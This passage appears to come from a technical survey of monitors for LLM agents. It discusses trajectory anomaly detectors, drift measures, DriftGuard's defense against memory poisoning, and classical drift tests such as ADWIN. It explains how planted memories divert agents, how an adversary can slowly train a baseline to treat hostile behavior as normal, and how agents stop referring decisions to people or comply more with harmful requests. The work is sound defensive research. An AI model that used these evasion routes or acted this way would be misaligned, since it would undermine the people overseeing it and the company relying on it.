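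Trajectory Guard and TrajAD can judge a purchasing agent on its first day because they don't need its history. They can also flag long-standing habits. If an agent has always read every invoice twice, a comparison with its own history would show this as normal, but TrajAD's training data label redundant steps as errors. However, neither detector has information about the company's own practices. If an agent that used to refer late invoices to a person starts paying them itself, neither detector would flag the change, because "read the invoice, find the order, pay the supplier" is still a sensible plan.

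### Changes after training

The three evaluations differ in how much they let change between training and testing.

| Detector | Source of "normal" | Source of anomalies | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Recorded runs of the monitored agent | Planted attacks and wrong content | None |
| Trajectory Guard | Public collections of tasks and valid plans | Steps inserted by GPT-5, and outside records of attacks and failures | New sources, but with anomalies only |
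| TrajAD | Correct solutions to 13 kinds of tasks | Corrupted copies of the solutions | One new field of tasks |

TrajAD had the most demanding test on new tasks. The researchers trained it on every field except tasks in simulated physical environments, then tested it on those. Macro-F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as with full training (83.8%), but the share of errors that TrajAD located correctly fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. This is good evidence that it learned something general about errors, but the test covered only one change from one collection of tasks to another and included no agent whose work changes over time.

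Other detectors have done much worse on new tasks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random normal session (0.5 is chance). A detector that used tool names and other data about the calls, but not their content, scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but 0.640 on new tasks. It had apparently learned which tools went with which task. The scores of detectors that also used the content fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891.

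A new model inside the agent can be just as disruptive. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, trained detectors on the runs of one language model at a time, using simulated attacks. The detectors were 92.7% accurate on new runs of the same model but 49.2% accurate on runs of five other models, which is no better than chance. Timing features varied most between models, though some of that variation may reflect the providers' servers. Training on all six models, with the model's identity as an added input, raised accuracy to 90.6%. Sanna advises retraining as soon as a model receives a major update.

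*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss. The researchers, who include some of TrajAD's developers, trained a detector on real agent runs instead of deliberately corrupted ones. On one model's runs, F1 was 0.793 when training included that model and 0.767 when it did not. The detector was trained on runs from five other models and read the text of each run, so it depended less on the habits of any one model. The researchers add that their results do not show how accurate the detector would be for agents with persistent memory or longer-running workflows.

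TraceAegis has no comparable test with a new agent model. The five language models in its evaluation ran the detector, not the agents. Since TraceAegis ignores timing, it may work better with a new model than Sanna's detectors did. A new tool would be a bigger problem. TraceAegis would flag every run that used the tool until it had a new profile, because the learning data would contain no sequences with that tool. Abbasi and colleagues measured a similar effect in a detector that reads sequences of tool names. When they hid all the names, as if every tool were new, its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

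Tests that follow a detector through time are rare. *Agent or Human?* (2026) includes one, but for the different task of recognizing code changes written by AI agents. For changes by the coding agent Copilot, a frozen detector's AUROC fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August without retraining, so a test in any single month would have been misleading. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) includes gradual drift in its test design, which has 12 simulated identities, each with its own training sessions. One identity's mix of tasks slowly gives way to another's, but this happens within a single session of about 51 calls, little more than a day's work for a purchasing agent.

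A company therefore cannot use the published scores of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and TrajAD to predict how many false alarms it would get in the sixth month, after a new model, two new tools and a new kind of order. The scores also don't show whether any of the detectors would notice an agent that changed a little every week. With TraceAegis, the company could learn a new profile each month to keep false alarms down, but any harmful change since the last profile would then count as normal. The evaluation used only one profile per agent, so it is unknown how much harm this would let through.

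## Agents that change over long use: the Agent Drift simulation and DriftGuard

An agent's behavior can change even if its operator doesn't change the model. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed, but its context, the text it reads before each step, changes. The context may include notes from earlier tasks, the record of the current session and messages from other agents. Such changes in behavior are difficult for a monitor that compares an agent with its own history, because no software update marks when they began.

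### Why an agent changes while its model stays fixed

Memory is the most direct cause. Many agents save records of finished tasks and rules derived from them, then retrieve some of this material for later tasks. Suppose a purchasing agent once pays a small late invoice without referring it to a person. Nobody objects, so it saves the rule "small late invoices need no referral" and follows it from then on. If somebody deletes the rule, the agent may derive it again from the remaining payment records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They found associations between old and newly derived rules, which fit the mechanism but do not prove it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a simpler route, in which the agent imitates a faulty record directly.

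Experience can also change an agent even when it contains no mistakes. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues let agents built on seven models collect experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. All seven carried out more of these requests than before. In one test on harmful browser tasks, the share GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length, the share was 38%, so the increase came from the content of the experience rather than the amount of text. The experience showed the agent how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent, where the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6% after the agent had accumulated memory.

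An agent can also lose information. When its record grows too long, its software usually replaces part of it with a summary, which may leave out a detail that matters later. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested agents over 50 to 200 generated sessions. Some agents still gave well-formed answers after the exact value they needed had disappeared from memory. Others confused similar facts or used an outdated value. A purchasing agent that relies on outdated information might keep paying a supplier that the company removed from its list months ago.

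The third cause is other agents, whose messages become part of the context. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days. In four of them, all agents used the same model, and the fifth had a mixture. Agents with the same model behaved differently in the mixed town than in a town where every agent used that model. With only one town per condition, chance may explain some of the difference.

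### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposed a way to measure such change in groups of cooperating agents, and distinguished three kinds of drift:

- Semantic drift is a gradual departure from the original intent. A financial agent might shift from describing risks to describing opportunities.
- Coordination drift is a breakdown in how agents work together. An agent that assigns tasks might come to favor certain colleagues and overload them.
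- Behavioral drift is the appearance of new strategies, such as storing intermediate results in the chat history instead of the designated memory.

The first 20 interactions of each workflow serve as the baseline. The Agent Stability Index (ASI) then summarizes later behavior in rolling windows of 50 interactions:

ASI = 0.30 × C + 0.25 × T + 0.25 × I + 0.20 × B

Each letter stands for the average of three scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means perfect stability. C covers the consistency of responses, including their meaning and the reasoning behind them. T covers which tools the agents call, in what order and with what inputs. I covers coordination between agents, and B covers the length of outputs, new types of error and how often people have to intervene. Rath counts drift as detectable when the index is below 0.85 and proposes an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

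This baseline is frozen, so drift does not become part of it, as it would with a rolling baseline. But it covers only 20 interactions. If each is one tool call, that is half a day's work for a purchasing agent, and an agent that handled only office supplies that morning would seem to drift when the first steel invoice arrived.

Averaging is a problem here, as it was in NIDES. No single score has a weight above 0.10, so if one score fell to zero and the other 11 stayed perfect, the index would still be at least 0.90, too high to count as drift. At least three scores have to fall to bring the index below 0.75.

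### Where the accelerating decline comes from

Rath applied the index to 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Its decline sped up from 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100 to 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Workflows with an index below 0.70 completed 50.6% of their tasks, while stable ones completed 87.3%.

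All of these figures come from a simulation. Rath modeled the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models instead of observing deployed agents, and the paper's longest observation period, 18 months, is simulated time. The results therefore follow from the simulation's assumptions, and the statistical significance tests cannot show that real agents behave the same way.

The paper does not give the simulation's equations, and offers the parameters on request. It does name three mechanisms: irrelevant material fills the context, inputs become less like the training data, and the agents' outputs return as later inputs. Only the last is clearly a feedback loop. In Rath's example, one needlessly long answer sets a precedent for more long answers. A simple model, which is not Rath's, shows why this assumption matters. Let D be the total fall in the index so far, and suppose that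 each interaction changes it as follows:

D(t + 1) = D(t) + r + g × D(t)

Here r is a constant push away from the baseline, and g is the effect of existing drift on further drift. If g is zero, the index falls in a straight line. If g is positive, the decline accelerates. A g of about 0.3% is enough to raise the rate of decline from 0.08 to 0.19 per 50 interactions over the 300 interactions between the midpoints of the two ranges. If g is negative, because the original instructions keep pulling the agent back, D settles at r / |g|. With r at 0.0016 (0.08 per 50 interactions) and g at −1%, the index would lose 0.16 and then stay level. Only observation of real agents can establish the sign of g.

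The reported decline has other weaknesses. Half of the workflows had at most 127 interactions, so the figures for interactions 300 to 400 come from a minority of long workflows, which may differ from the rest. The two rates also imply a loss of 0.54 points over those two ranges alone, yet Rath reports that the four parts of the index fell by only 45% to 46% over 500 interactions. These figures conflict unless they describe different workflows. The finding that drifting workflows needed about three times as many human interventions is also partly circular, because the index includes the rate of interventions.

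### Drift in real coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the best measurement so far of drift in real agents. They collected 57 long sessions from 29 people using the agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, mostly for programming. At several points in each session, they gave a model a copy of the context and asked it an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. They also asked each question after meaningless filler text of the same length as the context.

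A second model scored every answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual style of an AI assistant, which would normally deny having a favorite. The scoring model was not told which text had come before the question. Drift is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

Ding and colleagues first compared 23 models on a single session of 9,643 steps. For 17 of the models, the two scores differed by at least 0.3 points. They then tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions and found an average drift of 0.165. That average is uncertain, because five scoring models disagreed even on whether it was positive or negative. The pattern over time is more reliable. Drift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and then declined slightly. Replacing part of the record with a summary, which happened 169 times, changed drift by only 0.03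 on average.

Real sessions therefore showed no sign of the accelerating decline in Rath's simulation. *Drift No More?* (2025) similarly found that drift in multi-turn conversations settled at a finite level and that reminders of the goal reduced it. Both results fit a negative g better than a positive one. But ContextEcho measures the style of answers within one session, and does not show whether a purchasing agent would choose different suppliers after six months. Agents whose memory carries over from task to task may also drift differently. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, compliance with harmful requests rose quickly and then leveled off, but safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

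Longer observations exist, but the causes of the changes they record are harder to separate. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) followed six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents came to start far more conversations on their own, but during the same period the researchers removed an instruction against pursuing independent goals, changed how the agents' memory worked and gave them a daily allowance.

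A baseline from the agent's own past may miss drift that starts early. Some models in ContextEcho changed almost immediately and others after tens of steps, so the first 20 interactions could already contain much of the change. Ding and colleagues detected it because they compared each model with the same model in a different context, rather than with its own earlier answers.

### How DriftGuard tests a memory

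*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for individual memories. It uses "memory drift" to mean that a malicious or misleading memory diverts an agent from its task. This can happen in a single step, whereas the drift Rath describes is gradual.

Suppose that a purchasing agent retrieves four memories before it pays a steel supplier. An attacker planted one of them, which gives a false bank account for the supplier. To find out which memory matters, DriftGuard works as follows:

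1. It restores the agent's state just before the payment and lets the agent finish the task with all four memories.
2. A language model neutralizes one memory, which means that it removes suspected harmful instructions and keeps the harmless facts.
3. DriftGuard restores the same state again and lets the agent finish with the neutralized memory.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each of the other memories.

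The two runs in each comparison start with the same model, tools and random seed, so DriftGuard attributes any difference between them to the memory. It looks for two kinds of difference. Action drift is a change in the next action, and outcome drift is a change in how the task ends. The Memory Drift Score (MDS) records them as four values, each 0 or 1:

MDS = (y_act, y_att, y_vio, y_task)

- y_act is 1 if the next action differs in its tool, its inputs or the way it organizes the required calls.
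- y_att is 1 if an attack succeeds with the original memory but not with the neutralized one.
- y_vio is 1 if the agent violates a policy with the original memory but not with the neutralized one.
- y_task is 1 if the agent fails its legitimate task with the original memory but completes it with the neutralized one.

For the memory with the false account, the score is (1, 1, 1, 1). If the bank had blocked the payment, the attack would have failed and the score might be (1, 0, 0, 1), because the agent still chose the wrong account and the supplier still went unpaid. Since an agent may act differently from one run to the next, Pan and colleagues repeat each comparison R = 3 times and set each value by majority vote:

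y_c = 1 if y_c,1 + … + y_c,R > R/2

### The online detector and its results

These replays take too long to run while an agent is working, so Pan and colleagues use them only to produce training data. They trained a language model with seven billion parameters to predict the four values from the task, the steps so far and the retrieved memories. The model does not see the planned action or anything that happens later. It outputs four probabilities, and the highest is the memory's risk. If the risk reaches a threshold, another language model neutralizes the memory before the agent acts.

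The table shows how well the detector found harmful memories in three collections of attacks when the agent used GPT-5.6 Luna. AUPRC summarizes precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking would score the same as the share of memories that are harmful, which is 0.04 on MPBench. The baseline is Claude Opus 5, which received a few examples and was the best of the general models.

| Test set | Harmful memories | AUPRC, Claude Opus 5 | AUPRC, DriftGuard | Share caught when 10% of harmless memories are flagged |
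|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 67% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 0.48 | 0.61 | 73% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 0.13 | 0.24 | 55% |

DriftGuard is clearly better than a general model, but most of its alarms can still be false. Of 1,000 memories in MPBench, 41 are harmful. At the setting in the last column, the detector would catch 23 of them and flag 96 harmless ones. When the steps so far were removed from its input, AUPRC on AgentPoison fell from 0.61 to 0.47, so the text of a memory is often not enough to show whether it will do damage.

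False alarms do less harm here than in a system that blocks payments, because DriftGuard only rewrites the memory. It could therefore use very low thresholds, between 0.033 and 0.093. In tests with three kinds of attack on three further benchmarks, 20% to 77% of attacks succeeded without a defense, 7% to 14% with A-MemGuard, the best competing defense, and 3% to 6% with DriftGuard. DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds per task, compared with 6.2 seconds for A-MemGuard. The agents also completed more of their legitimate tasks with DriftGuard in all nine tests. But every test involved poisoned memories, so the results do not show how often rewriting would disrupt an agent whose memory is clean. Task success collapsed when the threshold was close to zero and DriftGuard rewrote nearly every memory.

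### Comparison with a counterfactual self

The Agent Stability Index compares an agent's behavior with its earlier behavior, while DriftGuard compares it with what the same agent would have done at the same moment if one memory had been different. If the false account had been in the purchasing agent's memory since its first day, payments to it would be part of the index's baseline and look normal. DriftGuard could flag the memory before the first payment because it doesn't need a period of uncorrupted history for comparison.

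It does need a definition of harm. Someone has to decide what counts as an attack, a policy violation or a completed task, and the neutralizing model has to recognize which parts of a memory are suspicious. If the supplier really has changed banks and the model mistakenly removes the new account number, the agent's next action changes, and y_act is 1 even though the memory was correct.

Producing the training data takes many runs. With K memories and R repetitions, each action requires R × K extra runs to the end of the task, plus R runs with the original memories. For four memories and three repetitions, that makes 15 runs per action. If a purchasing agent retrieves four memories before each of the four calls in an invoice, the runs for that invoice contain 15 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 150 calls. Labeling one day's 300 invoices would take 45,000 calls, compared with the 1,200 the agents originally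 made. The company would also need a test copy of its payment system, since the replays must not move real money.

Because DriftGuard changes one memory at a time, its replays can miss memories that work together. If two notes contain the same false account, the agent still pays the attacker when either one is neutralized, so both notes score zero. The trained detector may do better because it can recognize each note as suspicious by itself. One attack in the tests poisoned three memories per task and succeeded only 5% to 6% of the time. Harmless memories are a harder case. Zhao and colleagues found that agents became less safe as they retrieved more entries, even though every entry came from a harmless task. A neutralizing model would have nothing to remove from those entries.

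The comparison also cannot detect the effect of anything that both runs share. If a model update makes all 30 purchasing agents lenient on late invoices, each agent is lenient with both its original memory and the neutralized one. The effect of a long context or a misleading message from another agent also goes undetected, unless the agent has saved it as a memory.

Finally, DriftGuard can test only the memories that an agent retrieves, not those it has lost. Zhu and colleagues reverse the comparison and give the agent information that it should have had. They first supply the right entries from the agent's own memory, then the relevant passages from the original sessions. If the entries correct the answer, the agent had saved the fact but failed to retrieve it. If only the passages correct it, the fact was missing or damaged in memory. This test requires an answer key, which Zhu and colleagues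 have because they generated the sessions themselves, but a company would have to write one for its purchasing agents.

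## ADWIN: deciding when the reference window should move

A rolling baseline such as the IDES profile phases out old behavior at a fixed rate, whether or not anything has changed. A short half-life leaves little data to compare with, and a long one keeps outdated behavior in the baseline for months. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presented ADWIN, an algorithm that does not require choosing a half-life. It lengthens its reference window while the data look stable and shortens it when they change. ADWIN comes from research on concept drift, which is change over time in the process that generates the data a model learned from.

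### Kinds of concept drift

Suppose a model predicts an output y from inputs X. For an invoice, X might be the supplier and the amount, and y the correct decision, which is either to pay or to refer the invoice to a person. Concept drift has occurred between times t and u if the joint probability P(X, y) differs between them. Researchers separate two cases:

- Virtual drift is a change in the inputs, P(X). If the factory buys more steel in spring, the agents see more large invoices, but the correct decision on each invoice stays the same.
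- Real drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, P(y | X). If the company lowers its payment limit from $5,000 to $3,000, the correct decision on a $4,000 invoice changes, although the invoice looks the same as before.

A detector can find virtual drift from the inputs alone. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that finding real drift typically requires labels, which are the correct outputs. This is a problem for agent monitors because a trace records what an agent did, but not what it should have done. If the company removes a supplier from its approved list and an agent keeps paying that supplier, the agent's pattern of payments doesn't change.

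Drift also differs in how it unfolds. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, describe four patterns:

- Sudden drift happens at one moment, for example when a model update makes all the agents lenient on late invoices.
- In gradual drift, old and new behavior alternate for a while, and the new behavior becomes more frequent.
- Incremental drift passes through intermediate states without a clear boundary, like the agent whose daily calls rose by 0.4 every day. Some researchers count this as gradual drift.
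- In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns, like the busy last day of each quarter.

### How ADWIN works

ADWIN monitors one number per session, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the purchasing agents ask a person to confirm 60% of their payments, and each session handles one invoice. The number could be 1 if the agent asked for confirmation and 0 if it did not. After each session, ADWIN does the following:

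1. It adds the new value to the window.
2. It splits the window at every possible point into an old part with n₀ values and a recent part with n₁ values.
3. It compares the means of the two parts at each split.
4. If any difference exceeds the threshold for that split, it drops the oldest values until no difference does.

The threshold is

√((1/2m) × ln(4n/δ)), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and n = n₀ + n₁.

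A mean of few values is unreliable, so the threshold is higher when either part is short. The n inside the logarithm compensates for the large number of splits. The user limits false alarms by choosing δ. If the true mean has not changed, the probability that ADWIN shortens its window after any given session is at most δ. This guarantee assumes that sessions are independent, and a batch of similar invoices would violate that assumption.

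For a window of 1,000 sessions split into two halves of 500, with δ = 0.002, 1/m is 0.004 and the threshold is √(0.002 × ln 2,000,000), or about 0.17. The share of payments that an agent asks about would have to move by about 17 percentage points, for instance from 60% to 43%, for ADWIN to detect a change. A longer window reveals smaller changes, but it takes longer to fill. The table assumes 10 invoices a day per agent.

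| Sessions in each half | Change needed | Time to fill the recent half, one agent | Time to fill it, all 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 points | 5 days | Less than a day |
| 500 | 17 points | 50 days | Less than 2 days |
| 5,000 | 5.8 points | 500 days | 17 days |
| 50,000 | 2.0 points | Almost 14 years | 167 days |

Pooling data from the 30 agents lets ADWIN detect a change much faster if they all change together, but it hides a change in only one of them. If a single agent stops asking for confirmation, its own share falls by 60 points and the pooled share by only 2. ADWIN would need about half a year to detect this in the pooled data. It would need about 20 new sessions, or two days, in the agent's own data with 500 earlier sessions in the window.

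Bifet and Gavaldà also gave a tighter threshold that uses the measured variance of the data. It helps most with rare events, whose variance is small. For an event that occurs in 3% of sessions, it lowers the last threshold in the table from 2.0 points to about 0.7.

Unlike a baseline with a fixed half-life, ADWIN eventually reacts to steady drift, because its window keeps growing until the difference between older and newer sessions is large enough, but it may react very late. Suppose one agent's share of confirmed payments falls by 0.1 percentage points a day, and the window contains nothing from before the drift. Ignoring random variation, ADWIN first shortens the window after about 230 days, when the share has fallen from 60% to 37%. From then on, it drops old sessions about as fast as new ones arrive, and the window's mean stays about 12 points above the agent's current share.

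### The Page–Hinkley test and the Drift Detection Method

The Page–Hinkley test can react to slow drift sooner because it adds up small deviations. Each day it subtracts the average of all values so far, plus a small tolerance, from the new value and adds the result to a sum. It raises an alarm when the sum rises more than a chosen amount above its lowest point.

The purchasing agent makes 40 calls a day for 30 days, and the test has a tolerance of 2 calls and an alarm level of 40. If the daily count then rises by 0.4 a day, the test raises an alarm on day 22 of the drift, when the agent makes about 49 calls. If the count instead jumps to 60, the alarm comes on the third day. Both figures ignore ordinary variation. Under Denning's test with the 30-day half-life, the same slow drift never got more than 1.55 deviations from normal. CUSUM (cumulative sum) is a closely related test that usually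 measures deviations from a fixed expected value.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, monitors a predictor's errors instead of its inputs. If the predictor has been wrong in a share p of n cases, the standard deviation of that share is s = √(p(1 − p)/n). DDM stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by two stored standard deviations, and declares drift at three. If the lowest point was an error rate of 5% over 1,000 cases, the limits for p + s are 6.4% and 7.1%.

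DDM therefore needs to know which predictions were wrong, and agent monitors seldom have this information. Checking all 300 invoices a day would take people 50 hours at ten minutes each. Some errors are also discovered only weeks later, when an unpaid supplier complains.

Cerqueira and colleagues inserted changes into seven real datasets and compared how well 14 detectors found them. Most of the detectors, including ADWIN, Page–Hinkley and DDM, monitored the errors of a classifier that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction. Gradual changes were consistently harder to detect than sudden ones. ADWIN did fairly well on some kinds of change and poorly on others, and Page–Hinkley was among the worst in nearly every test, even after tuning. *What Changed?* (2026) also reports that ADWIN missed 60% of changes of one type in tests with simulated data.

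These results are limited evidence about slow drift in agents. Cerqueira and colleagues left out incremental drift, and they counted a gradual change as detected if the alarm came within a set delay after the change was complete. That criterion is reasonable for a predictor that needs retraining, but a purchasing agent may have made hundreds of bad payments by then.

### Detecting a change and approving it

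Drift detectors exist to keep predictors accurate, so the usual response to an alarm is to retrain the predictor. In Khan and Sadaoui's general procedure, the system retrains the classifier on recent data as soon as the detector finds drift. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes a common two-stage version. After a warning, the system collects recent data and trains a new classifier in the background. Once the detector confirms the drift, the new classifier replaces the old one.

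This makes sense for a weather model that was trained on autumn data and now receives winter data. The change of season doesn't need anyone's approval, and the model has to adapt to it. The retraining data also include the weather that actually occurred, so the new model can learn from the correct answers.

An agent monitor that retrains on unlabeled traces has no such correction. If the share of payments that the agents confirm falls from 60% to 43%, ADWIN makes 43% the new reference, whether the company told them to stop asking about small invoices or they picked up a bad habit from their memories. Like a baseline with a fixed half-life, ADWIN has no information about whether anyone approved the change.

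A safety monitor should therefore separate detecting a change from adopting it. After an alarm, it can keep the old window as its reference and store the new data separately until someone decides whether the change is acceptable. ADWIN is still useful here because the split with the clearest difference suggests when the change began, so a reviewer can look for a model update or a new instruction around that date. The cause may still be hard to find. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift may arise in users' prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools or its refusal policy.

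Reviewing only detected changes takes less work than checking every agent each month, but someone still has to review the harmless ones. When a change recurs, reviewers may have to make the same decision again, because ADWIN doesn't store the patterns it has dropped. A company could save approved patterns, such as a seasonal rise in steel purchases, and compare new data with them before asking for a review.

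*Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for language-model agents, includes an approval step of this kind. It compares prompts with stored examples of wanted and unwanted patterns. Users mark each alert as correct or false, and the system uses their answers to propose a new set of examples. It tests both the old and proposed sets before making the change. This protection depends on the users, because one who habitually dismisses alerts would train the detector to miss real problems.

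### Lane and Brodley's user profiles

Terran Lane and Carla Brodley encountered this problem ten years before ADWIN, when they built profiles of computer users from the commands those users typed. In *Detecting the Abnormal* (January 1997), they proposed handling drift by deleting command sequences that had not matched anything recently, but they did not consider that someone might exploit the updates. Two weeks later, in *An Application of Machine Learning to Anomaly Detection* (1997), they warned that an intruder could subvert an adaptive detector by "training it". The intruder would start with behavior that fits the profile, then change it slowly enough to avoid suspicion. The detector would somehow have to distinguish this from a legitimate user's normal drift.

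Lane and Brodley (1998), in *Approaches to Online Learning and Concept Drift for User Identification*, compared several ways of updating a profile. They used commands collected from eight users over more than a year. The detector compared each sequence of ten tokens (command names, options and similar symbols) with the most similar sequence in the profile, and averaged the results over 80 sequences. It built the initial profile from 1,000 tokens that they assumed contained no intruder activity.

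After that, nobody told the detector whether its judgments were correct. It never added sequences that it had judged abnormal, because they might have come from an intruder. For those it judged normal, Lane and Brodley tried four policies, of which three matter most here:

- The static policy adds nothing, which gives a frozen baseline.
- The uncertainty policy favors sequences that only just pass as normal.
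- The drift policy fits a straight line to recent similarity scores and adds sequences only while the line is falling, which suggests that the profile is becoming outdated.

To simulate an attack, they let the detector process up to 15,000 tokens from the profile's owner and then 1,000 from another user. The table shows the results for one owner, user 2, after 15,000 tokens.

| | Static | Uncertainty | Drift |
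|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's behavior accepted | 82.9% | 94.9% | 96.5% |
| User 3 detected | 96.1% | 71.0% | 52.9% |
| User 4 detected | 96.1% | 34.2% | 26.2% |
| User 6 detected | 95.2% | 50.6% | 34.9% |

Updating the profile reduced false alarms on the owner from 17% to between 4% and 5%, but made the detector miss about half or more of the activity of users 4 and 6. Lane and Brodley explain that once some hostile behavior has entered the profile, adding more becomes progressively easier.

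For user 5, by contrast, the detector with the drift policy accepted only 57.9% of the user's own behavior after 15,000 tokens, compared with 80.8% for the static profile. When the user took up new tasks, the detector classified them as abnormal and left them out of the profile, which became narrower. A detector that uses its own classifications to update a profile can therefore learn an intruder's behavior as normal or reject the owner's. Across all tests, the drift policy did at least as well as the static profile in 52% of comparisons on accepting the owner, but did worse in nearly 85% of those on detecting other users.

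The length of the reference window also mattered. For user 1, Lane and Brodley kept all sequences judged normal but set the alarm limits from either the whole profile or its most recent 1,000 tokens. After 15,000 tokens, the limits from the whole profile accepted 80.9% of user 1's behavior and detected 6.9% of user 2's. The limits from the recent window accepted 51.3% and detected 96.3%, so neither would have been satisfactory in practice.

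All these attacks began abruptly, when one person's commands replaced another's. The experiment did not include an intruder who trained the detector gradually, although Lane and Brodley had identified that threat a year earlier.

### Natural drift and attacks

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) describes this problem as adversarial drift, a special kind of concept drift that depends on the deployed classifier because attackers adapt to what it catches. Most drift detectors assume that drift is unrelated to the classifier.

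Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing detectors cannot distinguish real drift from adversarial drift, since they measure only how much two sets of data differ. An attacker can inject a consistent set of false data to make a system adapt when nothing has changed. During a real change, false data can slow or cancel the adaptation. But a system that treats all new patterns as hostile cannot adapt to real changes.

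Their own detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data. A lasting rise in its reconstruction error signals drift, and its training procedure reduces the influence of data that look corrupted. The approach assumes that attacks are usually periodic and make up a small part of the data, while natural drift becomes increasingly common. This is plausible for a stream with many independent contributors, but less so for an agent that has a false bank account for a supplier in its memory, because every payment to that supplier would be wrong and the pattern would persist. Even if the detector correctly found that nobody had tampered with the data, that would not show whether the company accepts the change.

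Drift alarms are also weak evidence of an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested a DDM variant that monitors the distance between errors on poisoned network data. Only a small share of the alarms coincided with the poisoning, and when the attack consisted of false labels, there was no clear overlap. Other research on poisoned network detectors has calculated how far an attacker with limited influence can move a baseline.

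### Drift tests on language-model agents

Researchers have recently begun to apply these tests to language models and agents. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM to accumulate signs of unusual behavior during a run. The detector learns what is usual from successful runs only, so it needs no examples of failure.

Setting the alarm level is difficult because classical methods often assume that normal data follow a simple, known distribution. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) calls this assumption impractical for the inputs and outputs of generative AI. One alternative is to set the level by simulation, as *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) does. It monitors a stream of model decisions with three tests, including CUSUM, and sets each test's alarm level so that at most 5% of simulated streams without a change trigger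 that alarm.

Results on real dialogues have been poor. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed detection rules on dialogues with GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. Within 33 turns, a CUSUM rule detected drift in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama 3 70B and in 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule detected drift in 11 and 16, respectively, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift. The study's first version of ADWIN never raised an alarm because its code omitted the variance term from the threshold. Correcting the code did not change the conclusions.

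A later version of CUSUM, which used the first 30 turns as a fixed baseline, worked better on synthetic data. It nearly always caught a shift of 0.5 within three turns, but caught a shift of 0.3 in only 45% of cases.

A fixed baseline also performed well in a simulation of slow drift. In *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), a simulated agent chose between safe, borderline and risky tools. After 50 steps of normal behavior, which served as the reference, the share of borderline tools rose steadily from 20% to 75% over 200 steps. Every step complied with the rules, so rule enforcement never triggered. The monitor detected the drift after about 126 steps, when the share had reached roughly 55%. The agent was scripted and did not use a language model, so the test does not measure how many false alarms a real agent's variation would cause.

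*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) reports a similar advantage over a monitor that only counts prohibited actions. In its simulation, permitted actions shifted before prohibited ones increased, so a monitor that compared the whole pattern of actions with expectations could raise an alarm earlier. This order was built into the simulation, and real failures may begin with a prohibited action.

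Any of these tests can also miss a change in behavior that doesn't affect the monitored number. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but begins to approve them for different reasons. It proposes monitoring the agent's written reasoning, but acknowledges that this text may not reflect how the agent decides. Similarly, if the purchasing agents kept asking for confirmation of 60% of their payments but stopped asking about the largest ones, ADWIN would leave its window unchanged.

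## Poisoned network detectors: how an adversary moves a learned baseline

Lane and Brodley feared an intruder who slowly "trains" an adaptive detector. This is baseline poisoning, which means deliberately feeding a baseline data that change what counts as normal. The result resembles the drift that an IDES profile absorbs, except that the adversary chooses its direction and speed. The adversary doesn't need access to the stored baseline and only has to send new data that the monitor accepts and learns from, just as any supplier can send the company an invoice. A company that relies on such a baseline needs to know how much data an attack would take, and research on network intrusion detectors has produced the most exact answers.

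### A running mean with a fixed radius

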